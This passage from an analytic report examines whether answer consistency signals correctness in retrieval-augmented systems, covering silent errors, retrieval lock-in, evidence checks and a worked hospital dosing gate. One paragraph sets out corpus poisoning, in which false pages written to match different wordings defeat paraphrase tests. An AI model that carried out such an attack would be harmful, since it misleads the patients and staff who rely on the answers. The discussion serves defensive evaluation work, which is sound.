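High document overlap means that the answers mostly rest on the same pages, but low overlap doesn't guarantee independent evidence, because different documents can copy the same error. Two wordings of a question may retrieve entirely different leaflets, giving an overlap of zero, and both return the same misprint.

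### How much agreement comes from fetching the same pages

On Natural Questions, the untrained system in the Con-RAG paper had a consistency of 64.9% where at least half the documents overlapped and 41.5% where they mostly differed. When every wording of a question received the same documents, the system's consistency over all the questions was 68.2%, close to the 64.9%.

Some of that gap could arise because questions with stable retrieval are easier. The fixed-document experiment rules this out by comparing the same questions under both conditions. The table shows how results change when every wording receives the documents fetched for the original question instead of those fetched for that wording. All figures are percentages for the untrained LLaMA system, and both accuracy columns refer to the paraphrases.

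| Dataset | Consistency, own → shared documents | Accuracy, own → shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 → 88.5 | 73.3 → 75.0 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 → 71.9 | 42.4 → 39.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 → 76.4 | 32.7 → 33.3 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 → 69.7 | 11.0 → 15.0 |
| ELI5 | 62.8 → 74.2 | 71.3 → 70.3 |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 → 68.2 | 58.8 → 57.9 |

Sharing documents raised consistency by 13 points on average and accuracy by 0.2 points. A developer who looked only at consistency might wrongly conclude that the system had become much more reliable.

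On MuSiQue, the extra agreement was largely on wrong answers. When different wordings of a question shared documents, at least 54.7% of answer pairs agreed on a wrong answer. This lower bound is consistency minus accuracy, and some of the matching answers may be repeated refusals. When each wording retrieved its own documents, only 48.2% of pairs agreed, whether right or wrong.

### Retrieval lock-in

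*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* studies repeated samples of one prompt, where the documents change even less. One question asks for the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the system looked up Ramesses II, who has a temple nearby. It answered "Ramesses II" in all five samples, even though the retrieved passages contradicted that answer.

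The paper calls a wrong answer a silent error if it shows no variation across the samples. This requires that all the samples have the same meaning and that they show zero spread on a second measure, which compares numerical representations of the texts. Retrieval lock-in is a silent error in which all the samples rest on the same defective retrieval result. In absence lock-in, the retriever finds nothing usable each time and the model answers from memory. In presence lock-in, the retriever returns related but wrong material each time, as in the Osireion case.

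Silent errors can have causes other than lock-in. The model may be so strongly biased toward a wrong answer that it gives that answer despite good documents, or the benchmark's answer may be disputable. The paper therefore treats the rate of silent errors as an upper limit on the rate of lock-in.

The experiments used a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes are entities such as people or drugs and the links are relations between them. A language model built the graph from the source passages. To answer a question, the system finds the entities the question names, follows their links for up to two steps (four on MuSiQue) and collects the passages they came from. If it can't find a good starting entity, it uses ordinary text search instead. The system logs each step, so a researcher can check whether it found nothing or followed the wrong entity.

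The study compared this system with ordinary retrieval on six question sets. Both systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and sampled five answers per question.

| Question set | Wrong answers, ordinary retrieval | Silent (%) | Wrong answers, graph retrieval | Silent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 25 | 84 | 27 | 67 |
| RealMedQA | 11 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| HotpotQA | 78 | 59 | 94 | 46 |
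| HotpotQA, shared corpus | 58 | 45 | 73 | 18 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61 | 79 | 76 | 55 |
| MuSiQue | 47 | 51 | 57 | 42 |
| All | 280 | 59 | 339 | 42 |

With ordinary retrieval, 59% of errors showed no disagreement among the five samples. This count leaves out some cases where the samples differed in wording but meant the same thing. Including every case where all five had the same meaning raises the figures to 67% for ordinary retrieval and 52% for graph retrieval. The rates also vary widely between datasets. PubMedQA allows only yes, no or maybe, so wrong answers have few ways to differ, and RealMedQA had too few errors for a precise estimate.

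More samples would not have solved the problem. In a separate test on 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, 68% of the errors with ordinary retrieval were still silent after 20 samples.

Graph retrieval had fewer silent errors, perhaps partly because its passages varied more between samples. On the shared-corpus version of HotpotQA, its passages overlapped by 52% on average, compared with 83% for ordinary retrieval. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because graph retrieval also had a much lower silent rate on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the overlap was nearly the same for both systems (80% and 84%).

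Having fewer silent errors also didn't make agreement more informative on the shared-corpus set. The paper's own agreement measure had an AUROC of 0.67 for both systems. Varied retrieval exposes more wrong answers by making them disagree, but it can also make right answers disagree, which offsets the benefit.

### When retrieval finds nothing

The paper also reports a stress test with text search and the system's other fallbacks turned off. On RealMedQA, a set of clinical questions, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 67.0%. Of the 66 wrong answers, 48 were silent. In each of these cases, the retriever had returned nothing usable and the model gave the same wrong answer from memory five times.

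In this test, the AUROC for agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.23, which means wrong answers were usually more consistent than right ones. On the questions where the retriever returned something, the AUROC was still 0.79. A simple check for empty retrieval would have caught all 48 silent errors without comparing any answers.

Asking the model how likely its answer was to be right also worked well here, with an AUROC of 0.89. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA under normal settings, the same method had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. A model may report low confidence when it guesses without documents, but high confidence when it has plausible documents about the wrong entity.

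Turning off the fallbacks made empty retrieval much more common than it would be in normal use. Under normal settings, the graph system made 141 silent errors. The logs recorded the retrieval route for 89 of them, and none of the 89 came from empty retrieval. The system had therefore retrieved some material for at least 63% of the silent errors, which makes them candidates for presence lock-in. The logs don't show how many of those errors were based on wrong material.

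### What the diagnosis can detect

The paper proposes two checks to use alongside agreement. An evidence check uses a language model to classify each retrieved passage as supporting the answer, contradicting it or neither. The score runs from 0, if every passage supports the answer, to 1, if every passage contradicts it. A graph check tests whether links in the graph connect the entities in the question to the entity in the answer, and whether the path has the expected length.

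At least one of the two checks flagged 134 of the 141 silent errors (95%), but the graph check also flagged most right answers. It flagged 127 of the silent errors (90%), and the published counts imply that it flagged at least 476 of the 778 right answers (61%). A graph flag therefore raises the odds that an answer is a silent error rather than a right answer by a factor of at most about 1.5.

Combining the checks works better than using agreement alone. The paper tested a rule that passes an answer only if its samples vary no more than the median for its question set, the passages don't contradict it on balance, and the graph supports it. The rule passed 86 of 1,117 answers, and 79 of them (91.9%) were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers and 81.4% of the same number selected by agreement alone.

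Of the 86 answers that passed, 48 came from RealMedQA, where nearly all answers were right anyway. All 48 were right, but a random selection of 48 RealMedQA answers would have contained no errors about one time in twenty. On the other five sets, 31 of the 38 answers that passed were right (82%), compared with 63% of all answers on those sets. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, only slightly above the best ratio for three matching runs in Mehta's experiment. The rule also rejected more than nine out of ten answers, most of which were right.

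Automated judges scored the answers, so the clinical result still needs confirmation by medical experts. Both checks can also miss errors that come from the retrieved documents. In a case about the Baltic Cup, the system retrieved coherent material about the wrong entity. The passages supported the wrong answer, the graph connected it to the question and all the samples agreed, so every check indicated low risk. The paper leaves this kind of lock-in as an open problem. An answer of 40 mg taken from an outdated dosing table would pass in the same way, because the table supports it.

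### Varying the evidence as well as the wording

A defender of consistency can reply that these failures come from poor testing. If repeated answers use the same documents, the test should vary the documents too. A correct answer should stay the same if several good sources support it, while an answer that depends on one faulty page may change.

Choosing passages more randomly isn't enough. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* tested this on 100 clinical questions with the fallbacks turned off, drawing the final ten passages at random from a shortlist of forty. Average overlap between samples fell from 67% to 29%, but the number of silent errors stayed at 24. All 24 came from empty retrieval, where there were no passages to vary. The test doesn't show how random selection would affect presence lock-in, but it does show that average overlap can be low even when nothing changes on some questions.

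R2C, a method published in October 2025 by Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, is designed for systems that alternate between searching and reasoning. It disturbs this process and measures how much the answers vary, so the variation can come from the retriever as well as the generator. In the zelphane example, a disturbed search might use "renal impairment" and find the current table. R2C could expose the outdated source this way, but only if the disturbance was large enough to change what the retriever found.

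Sun, Liu and Shao (2026), in *CQC-RAG*, change the order of the documents but not the pool they come from. Their hypothesis is that a right answer keeps a high confidence score when the question is reworded, while the score of an answer based on irrelevant text fluctuates. The method has six steps:

1. The retriever fetches one pool of documents.
2. A language model writes four paraphrases of the question without changing any names.
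3. For each of the five wordings, a second search model ranks the pool again and keeps the top five passages, or ten for questions that need several pieces of evidence.
4. For each wording, the generator quotes the sentence that answers the question, then answers from that quotation alone. This gives five candidate answers, each with its evidence.
5. A different language model judges whether each answer and its quotation are valid for each of the five wordings. The method takes the probabilities the judge assigns to "yes" and "no" and rescales them to add up to 1.
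6. The method averages the five "yes" probabilities for each candidate, subtracts a penalty if they vary, and chooses the candidate with the highest score.

If $\mu$ is the mean probability for a candidate and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance across the wordings, the score is

$$S = \mu - 0.5\,\mu \cdot \mathrm{Var}.$$

Suppose the judge gives one answer 0.95 under four wordings and 0.20 under the fifth. The mean is 0.80, and the variance of 0.09 lowers the score to 0.764. An answer rated 0.78 under every wording scores 0.78, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean. But the penalty is always less than 0.1, so it can change the ranking of two answers only when their means differ by less than that. The score mostly reflects how valid the judge considers the answer on average.

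With Qwen3-8B as the generator, exact match on TriviaQA rose from 49.2% with plain RAG to 59.7% with CQC-RAG, and on MuSiQue from 12.3% to 32.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to their consistency framework, but removing parts of the method one at a time suggests another explanation.

| Version | TriviaQA, exact match (%) | MuSiQue, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.4 | 32.9 |
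| Same wording throughout, with random sampling | 59.9 | 32.5 |
| Each answer judged under one wording only | 59.6 | 31.4 |
| No requirement to quote evidence first | 44.5 | 24.3 |

Making the generator quote its evidence accounts for 16 points on TriviaQA and 9 on MuSiQue. Judging each answer under all five wordings adds only 0.8 and 1.5 points, or about 15 questions on each set. These comparisons come from a single run, so gains this small could partly be due to chance.

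A second comparison is more favourable to the full method, which chose better than majority vote did, especially on hard questions. When Sun and colleagues chose among the same candidate answers by majority vote, exact match was 58.2% on TriviaQA and 27.0% on MuSiQue. Much of the full method's advantage probably comes from judging the quoted evidence, since exact match on MuSiQue was already 31.4% when each answer was judged under only one wording.

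CQC-RAG can help when the pool contains both a good page and a distracting one. The good page may rank higher under some wordings, and the judge can then compare the two quotations. But CQC-RAG adds no new evidence after the first search. If the pool contains only the old dosing table, all five wordings produce the same quotation and the same dose. The judge will probably accept "40 mg" every time, so that answer gets a high mean and almost no variance.

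### Judging the evidence directly

Other methods examine the documents or their relation to the answer instead of checking whether answers agree. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* discusses three of them. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) train a small model to predict a retrieved passage's utility for answering the question, without drawing repeated samples. FRANQ (Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), a faithfulness-aware uncertainty method, separates whether an answer is true from whether it follows from the retrieved text. SURE-RAG (2026) estimates whether the retrieved passages together contain enough evidence, so that the system can withhold an answer if they don't.

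The next table shows which causes of error each kind of check can expose. Its entries follow from what each check compares, not from a single experiment.

| Cause of the shared error | Repeating the prompt | Rewording with a new search | Faithfulness | Passage utility or sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated source | No, if retrieval is stable | Only if some wordings find the current source | No | Unlikely, because the old page looks relevant |
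| Missing source | Only if the model's guesses vary | Yes, if the source exists and some wordings find it | Only if the scorer requires support | Yes |
| Several sources with one copied error | No | Only if some wordings find a source without the error | No | Unlikely |
| Correct source, misread each time | No | Only if the new wording or page changes the reading | Yes | No |

Separating truth from faithfulness, as FRANQ does, matters most when the retrieved document is wrong or missing. An answer can then be correct but unfaithful, for example if the model gives the current dose from its training instead of the outdated dose in the document. A filter based on faithfulness alone would reject the current dose and accept the outdated one. But a method that estimates truth still needs evidence beyond the faulty document. The model's training can provide this for a common drug, but is less likely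 to for a rare one.

Needed sources may be missing more often in practice than in most benchmarks, which often supply a small pool that includes the right passages. On the shared-corpus version of HotpotQA, the top ten results included all the needed passages when the pool held ten passages, but only 55% of them when it held 2,489. A hospital's document store could be much larger, so good results on a small pool don't show how often the system will find the right page.

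Someone can also create a shared error deliberately by planting false documents in the store, an attack known as corpus poisoning. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* describes presence lock-in as the accidental counterpart of this attack. An attacker could defeat a test that rewords the question by planting several pages with the same false dose, each written to match different wordings. The retriever would fetch different pages as the wording changed, but they would all give the same wrong answer.

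## Whether a repeated wrong answer is worse than a varying one

Some shared errors will pass all of these checks and reach users. The Con-RAG paper argues that a wrong answer that never varies is preferable to answers that are "both inconsistent and wrong", which are less predictable and contradict each other. The opposing view is that a contradiction at least warns the user. The paper partly supports this view by predicting that people will rely more on a consistent system even when it is wrong.

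Whether a repeated wrong answer is worse than a varying one depends on how often the varying answers are right. If the correct limit is 20 mg and a system answers 40, 10 and 30 mg, it is never right, so a system that always answers 40 mg would be no less accurate. If it answers 20, 40 and 20 mg, two out of three users get the right limit, while a system that always answers 40 mg would mislead all three. A fair test therefore compares two systems with the same accuracy.

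### Two systems that are right 95% of the time

Suppose a service gives the zelphane limit for patients with any of 20 medical conditions, and 1,000 people ask about each condition. The consistent system always gives the wrong limit for kidney disease and the right one for the other 19 conditions. The varying system has a 5% chance of being wrong each time someone asks, whatever the condition, and its errors are independent.

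| | Consistent system | Varying system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong answers to 20,000 people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers to the 1,000 who ask about kidney disease | 1,000 | about 50 |
| Wrong answers to the 1,000 who ask about any other condition | 0 | about 50 |
| Chance that a person who asks three ways sees a contradiction | 0% | 14% |
| The same chance if the first answer was wrong | 0% | over 99% |
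| Chance that most of the three answers agree on a wrong dose | 5% | at most 0.7% |

The 14% is what remains after subtracting the 86% chance ($0.95^3$) that all three answers are right. Three matching wrong answers are too rare to change this figure much.

Asking three times therefore protects users of the varying system very well but doesn't help users of the consistent one. However, a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. About two-thirds of users who see a contradiction got the right answer the first time and could make things worse by switching. Anyone who sees one would need to go with the majority answer or look up the dose.

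The consistent system also concentrates the harm on one group. Everyone who asks about kidney disease gets the wrong dose, which seems unfair to those patients even though both systems make the same number of errors. A second opinion may not catch the error, because a doctor and a pharmacist who both consult the consistent system will get the same wrong dose, and each may take the other's agreement as confirmation.

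### Finding the error and fixing it

A tester who knows the right limit for kidney disease needs to ask the consistent system only once to find the error. The varying system would pass the same test 95% of the time, so the tester would have to ask 14 times for an even chance of seeing an error and 59 times for a 95% chance. If the error occurred only once in 1,000 answers, a 95% chance would take about 3,000 attempts.

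*Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (2024) shows how tests can miss intermittent faults. It tested models for biased answers, not factual errors, asking each question three times. For 9.1% of multiple-choice questions and 10.6% of "why" questions, only one of the three answers was biased. The paper notes that people rarely repeat a question in practice, so they may encounter more bias than its conservative scoring suggests.

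The consistent error is also easier to fix. If it comes from an outdated dosing table, replacing the table corrects the answer for everyone who asks later. But if a patient reports a wrong dose from the varying system, staff who repeat the question will get the right answer 19 times out of 20 and may conclude that the patient misread the dose.

This advantage is limited, because one test finds a consistent error only if it covers the affected question. If a service can answer 10,000 questions and the tester checks 500 of them, a consistent system with a 5% error rate would show about 25 errors and leave about 475 among the untested questions. The varying system would also show about 25 errors, but they would reveal a fault that affects every question.

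Repeating a question reveals only errors that vary, so the tester also needs to know the right answers. Two student comments in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), though only anecdotes, illustrate this. One student described code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but didn't work when tested. Another described a model that kept contradicting itself about pin numbers. The second student could see the problem by reading the answers, while the first had to run the code. Code at least fails quickly, whereas a wrong drug dose may show no effect for weeks.

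### How people respond to contradictions

A contradiction is useful as a warning only if people notice it and change what they do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. These participants rated their confidence at 6.15 out of 7 on average, slightly above the 5.97 average when participants accepted a right answer.

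The participants then repeated the tasks and questioned ChatGPT further. Some said they became more confident when it gave the same answer several times and less confident when it changed its answer. They kept their own answer in 44 of 47 tasks and corrected a wrong one in the other three. In two of these, ChatGPT had switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Variation helped these users, while a repeated wrong answer would probably have made them more confident. The group was too small to show how common either effect is.

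In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, using prepared responses from a fictional AI system called Theta. The responses came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

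| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right (%) | Agreement when Theta was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

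The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so a reader could use them to catch Theta's mistakes. Links would not help if the source itself caused the error, as the outdated dosing table did.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million of the continent's 430 million. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

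This result probably overstates how well contradictions work as warnings in general. The researchers did not create the contradictions or assign them at random, so part of the gap may come from the three questions in which they occurred. All three explanations also contained the facts needed to find the right answer; the Brazilian figures, for example, work out at about half. A patient who sees 20 mg in one answer and 40 mg in another knows that something is wrong but has no such facts to show which dose is right.

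Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) addressed the first of these problems in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, a follow-up published at a 2026 conference. They gave 604 new participants the same questions and varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether its explanation contradicted itself. One response stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there is completely banned. Participants also rated the mental abilities of language models, either before or after the questions, and three-quarters of them first watched a short video that presented these models as machines, tools or companions.

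Participants who saw the "machines" video became less likely to rely on contradictory responses. Users' beliefs about the system may therefore partly determine how well a contradiction works as a warning. But the main analysis did not test whether contradictions reduced reliance more when Theta was wrong than when it was right. A useful warning should do that, because otherwise it also discourages people from relying on right answers.

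### Several answers side by side

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested contradictions between answers, which are closer to what a user sees after rewording a question. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person answered, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

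Inconsistent passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability by about 0.16 standard deviations but raised their scores on questions about the text by about 0.13. Some participants said the conflict made them stop and read more carefully. The improvement was clear for people who read two passages but disappeared for those who read three.

Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched from their first answer to the one in most of the passages. The next table combines their published counts for people who read two or three passages and whose first answer differed from the AI's.

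| First answer | Passages | Switched to the AI's majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All wrong | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Right | Two of three wrong | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Wrong | All right | 25 of 26 (96%) |
| Wrong | Two of three right | 27 of 38 (71%) |

The first row supports the warning that a consistently wrong system looks authoritative, since nearly everyone who started with the right answer gave it up. Contradictions made people about 25 percentage points less likely to switch, whether the majority was right or wrong. They seem to have made people generally more cautious without making them better at telling which answer to trust. One participant felt confident because two of the three passages named Germany. Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, though a wrong passage can also be logical and fluent.

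These numbers are small, and the experiment used only one question. The researchers also treated the final answer as a test of reading comprehension, so some people may have repeated what the passages said without believing it.

People don't always treat disagreement between a system's answers as a fault. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants who saw several responses at once compared them to check the information. Some disagreement made the system seem more knowledgeable, and users may welcome different perspectives on subjective matters. But if a question has one right answer, such as a dose limit, users who reacted this way would miss a warning that the answer may be wrong.

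### Contradictions that no single user sees

Varying answers can serve as a warning only if someone sees that they conflict. If the varying system gives one patient an answer of 20 mg and another an answer of 40 mg, neither patient knows that the answers differ. The experiments above don't apply to this case because their participants saw the conflict.

If people usually ask only once, users may not notice most of the inconsistency in a deployed system. Suppose one in 20 users of the varying system asks a question three different ways. Of 1,000 users whose first answer is wrong, about 50 would see a contradiction, and the other 950 would have no more warning than users of the consistent system. The system's operator could compare answers across users, but only if it keeps records and can match questions that mean the same thing.

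Inconsistency can do harm even when nobody notices it, because small differences in how a question is worded may determine which patient gets the wrong dose. Ganesh discusses a related problem in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*. Several models can perform equally well overall but treat individuals differently, so an arbitrary choice between them affects people's lives.

Visible inconsistency also causes problems. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) warns that it can leave users unsure whether an AI agent has done what they asked, whether it could do the same again and how to steer it. This supports the Con-RAG paper's criticism of unpredictable answers. Staff can learn to work around an error if they know it always occurs in the same place, but not if it could appear in any answer.

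### Checking, repair and lasting harm

If each user asks a question only once and nobody checks the answers or repairs the system, the two systems give the same expected number of wrong answers. Neither is safer overall unless some errors do more damage than others. If people do check, which system is better depends on how they do it. Users who ask again are better off with the varying system, while a tester with an answer key can do more about the consistent system's errors.

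Correcting an error quickly matters as much as finding it. Suppose 20,000 patients, 1,000 with each of the 20 conditions, ask for their dose limit once a month for a year. Without any correction, each system would give about 12,000 wrong answers. If someone corrects the kidney dosing table after the first month, the consistent system would give only about 1,000, while the varying system would still give about 12,000 unless its developer found a way to reduce errors across all questions. If the correction takes all year, the consistent system loses this advantage.

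In the same example, which system is worse depends on whether the harm is reversible. Without repairs, the consistent system gives 1,000 patients the wrong dose in all 12 months. The varying system gives about 9,200 patients at least one wrong dose, but most of them get only one or two. If only repeated overdoses cause permanent damage, the consistent system is much worse. If a single overdose can cause it, the varying system puts about nine times as many people at risk.

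The Con-RAG paper's preference is therefore most convincing for something like a bank's instructions for closing an account. The bank knows the right instructions, can test the system against them, can correct a faulty page quickly and can usually compensate customers. The preference is least convincing for something like the dose of a rare drug, when the hospital has no reliable answer to test against and a mistake can't be undone. A pharmacist who asks a system whose answers vary may see two different doses after asking twice, and look for another source before the patient takes anything.

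## How to use consistency measures in a high-stakes system

A pharmacist who sees two different doses and checks another source is using inconsistency well. A hospital can build the same check into a system, but it also needs to know how many of the system's wrong answers are consistent. Suppose an assistant answers staff questions about drugs from the hospital's own documents, which include the two zelphane tables described earlier, the old one (40 mg for "kidney disease") and the current one (20 mg for "renal impairment").

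### Build a labelled test set

The hospital starts with questions from its own pharmacy log, because error rates on finance exams or trivia may not apply to questions about drug doses. Two pharmacists separately look up each correct answer in an approved reference, without seeing the assistant's answer, and settle any differences. If this answer key is wrong for 1% of questions, the hospital can't confirm an error rate much below 1%.

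A random sample would be mostly easy questions about common drugs. Suppose 92% of staff questions concern common drugs, 6% concern rare drugs, unusual combinations or other topics pharmacists find hard, and 2% concern information that changed in the past six months. The hospital puts each question in one group and oversamples the two small groups, taking 600 questions from the first group, 250 from the second and 150 from the third. The third group is the most likely to expose outdated pages.

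The hospital finalizes this set of questions before seeing any results and doesn't show it to the developers. If they adjusted the assistant until it passed these questions, the score would no longer predict how it handles others.

### Check the paraphrases

Each question needs five wordings with the same correct answer. A language model can draft them, but a pharmacist should check them, because a small change in a medical term can change the answer. "Renal impairment" is a fair substitute for "kidney disease" and is useful because it may lead the search to the current table. "Kidney failure" is narrower and could have a different limit. Wordings that staff have used are better than drafted ones because they include the abbreviations and misspellings the assistant will receive.

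The hospital should also produce the wordings in the same way each time it runs the test. If it changed its paraphrasing model and its assistant together, it could not tell which one had caused a difference in the results. Zhang and colleagues used six combinations of tested model, paraphrasing model and checking model, and the share of answers that were consistent but wrong ranged from 4.2% to 6.3%. Changing only the checking model moved the share by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

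### Measure accuracy and all three levels of consistency

The hospital measures accuracy on every wording of each question, then measures the retriever, generator and end-to-end consistency defined in the Con-RAG paper. It runs these tests with the settings staff will use, including any random sampling.

Suppose the original zelphane question and two of its paraphrases contain "kidney disease" and retrieve the old table. The other two paraphrases contain "renal impairment" and retrieve the current one. Each search returns five documents, and the four besides the table are the same for every wording.

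| Measure | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Average document overlap | 80 |
| Generator consistency, with the original question's documents | 100 |
| End-to-end consistency | 40 |
| Accuracy across the five wordings | 40 |

The one document that differs determines the dose, so an overlap of 80% should not reassure the hospital. Generator consistency is 100% because all five wordings receive the old table and produce 40 mg. The gap between 100% and 40% shows that the search causes the disagreement, so the hospital should remove the old table and make the search treat the two terms as equivalent.

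Low generator consistency would instead suggest a problem with the model or its instructions. If consistency were high at all three levels but accuracy were low, a pharmacist would need to inspect the sources and how the assistant reads them.

### Report the four combinations question by question

The hospital counts the system as consistent on a question if all five wordings produce the same dose, and as correct if its answer to the original wording is correct. For questions without a single short answer, pharmacists list the facts that a good answer must contain and check each answer for them. Suppose the results are as follows.

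| Group | Consistent, right | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong | Consistent, wrong | Error rate among consistent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (600) | 546 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Rare or hard (250) | 150 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 14.3 |
| Recently changed (150) | 96 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 23.8 |
| All (1,000) | 792 | 82 | 59 | 67 | 7.8 |

Average accuracy and average consistency alone would not show how often the assistant is consistently wrong, or on which questions. It is right on 87.4% of the questions and consistent on 85.9%, but those figures would fit any number of consistent errors from 0 to 126, and the actual number is 67. Consistency is also a much weaker sign of accuracy for recently changed information, where nearly a quarter of the consistent answers are wrong.

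The hospital should keep the list of individual questions as well as the counts. If most of the 30 consistent errors on changed information come from a few outdated pages, replacing those pages will correct them.

The test set oversamples difficult questions, so its totals overstate the error rate in daily use. Weighting the results to match the mix of questions staff ask gives 568 wrong answers per 10,000, of which 284 are consistent. This lowers the share of consistent answers that are wrong from 7.8% to about 3.1%.

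### Decide what the gate may do

Low consistency is a good reason for the assistant to check further before answering. It can search once more with different terms. If the answers still conflict, it should show a pharmacist the conflicting passages or, if no pharmacist is available, say that it has no reliable answer and name the reference to consult.

The number of extra searches needs a limit. Suppose each new attempt at an unstable question has a 20% chance of producing five matching answers by luck. An assistant allowed ten attempts would get 89% of these questions through the gate, and the matching answers could easily be wrong.

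High consistency should only let an answer continue to the ordinary checks. It must not replace a source check or a review that the hospital would otherwise require, and the screen should not label the answer "verified". In the experiments discussed earlier, passing a consistency gate multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 2.4 at most. People also tend to trust a system that never contradicts itself. For drugs where one wrong dose could kill, a pharmacist should review every answer regardless of its consistency score.

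A stricter gate withholds more answers, and someone has to spend time on each withheld answer. The next table applies the hospital's results to 10,000 ordinary questions. The row for four matching answers uses additional invented figures.

| Rule for releasing an answer | Answers withheld | Errors released | Error rate of released answers (%) | Errors caught per 100 extra answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
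| Release everything | 0 | 568 | 5.7 | – |
| At least four of five wordings agree | 420 | 390 | 4.1 | 42 |
| All five agree | 856 | 284 | 3.1 | 24 |
| All five agree, and the information has not changed recently | 1,024 | 244 | 2.7 | 24 |
| As above, and the question is not rare or hard | 1,444 | 184 | 2.2 | 14 |

The first step catches the most errors per review, because 42 of every 100 answers it withholds are wrong. Sending all questions about recently changed information to a pharmacist catches as many errors per review as requiring a fifth matching answer. Even the strictest rule releases 184 wrong answers, all of which are about common drugs and were given consistently.

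If a review takes five minutes, the strictest rule requires about 120 hours of pharmacists' time per 10,000 questions. Withholding an answer can also do harm at night, when a patient is waiting for a dose and nobody is there to give a better answer. The hospital has to weigh the harm from delays against the harm from errors. It should also test the chosen rule on new questions, because the rule that looks best on one test set may have done so partly by chance.

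### Diagnose the gate before use, and disclose what it misses

Zhang and colleagues recommend that, before relying on a consistency gate in a new field, developers label a small sample of questions from that field and estimate how many answers are consistent but wrong. The hospital's table of four combinations provides this estimate.

They also propose that anyone who reports a consistency score should disclose three more figures, broken down by how the test altered the questions.

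| Field | Finance experiment (%) | Invented hospital test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the certified set | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Share of all errors that are consistent | 60.2 | 53.2 |
| Share of consistent errors that are identical across variants | 77.7 | 100 |

The first field gives the risk of error in the answers staff will see, and the second gives the share of all errors that the gate misses. The third should show how consistently the missed errors recur, but it depends on the gate's design. The hospital's gate requires five answers with the same dose, so its third figure is 100% by definition. As noted earlier, the 77.7% from finance probably reflects the share of multiple-choice questions.

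A more useful third figure is the share of consistent errors that persist when the questions are reworded. The hospital can measure this by asking the 67 questions behind those errors again, in five new wordings each. If 48 of them still get the same wrong dose every time, the figure is 72%, and the new wordings would have exposed only the other 19 errors.

The breakdown matters because models fail in different ways. When the test reversed a question's meaning, consistent errors made up 6.3% of GPT-5.5's results and 0.2% of Claude Opus 4.5's. When the test paraphrased the question, GPT-5.5 had the lower rate, 5.3% compared with 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. A hospital that switches models therefore has to repeat the diagnostic.

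### Work out how many answers to label

Zhang and colleagues do not specify how large the sample should be. The size depends on the error rate the hospital wants to rule out. If the true error rate of the certified set is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

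The hospital needs 299 answers without an error if $p$ is 1%, and 2,995 if $p$ is 0.1%. If it finds any errors, it needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Errors found in the sample | Answers needed to support a rate below 1% | Answers needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The hospital must choose the sample size in advance. If it kept adding answers until the result looked good enough, the real confidence would be lower than 95%.

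The hospital's first test found 67 errors among 859 certified answers, far too many to support an error rate below 1%. After repairing its sources, the hospital needs to test the system on new questions drawn at random from daily use. The gate passes about 91% of those, so 330 questions should give about 300 certified answers. If none of those answers are wrong, the test would support an error rate below 1%, which still allows for about 90 wrong answers among the 9,144 released per 10,000 questions. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,300 questions, again with no errors among the certified answers, and would still allow for about nine wrong answers per 10,000 questions.

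These answers must be independent. Answers to five wordings of one question count as one answer, and answers to 30 questions that depend on the same dosing table may be little better than one, because a single mistake in the table would make them all wrong.

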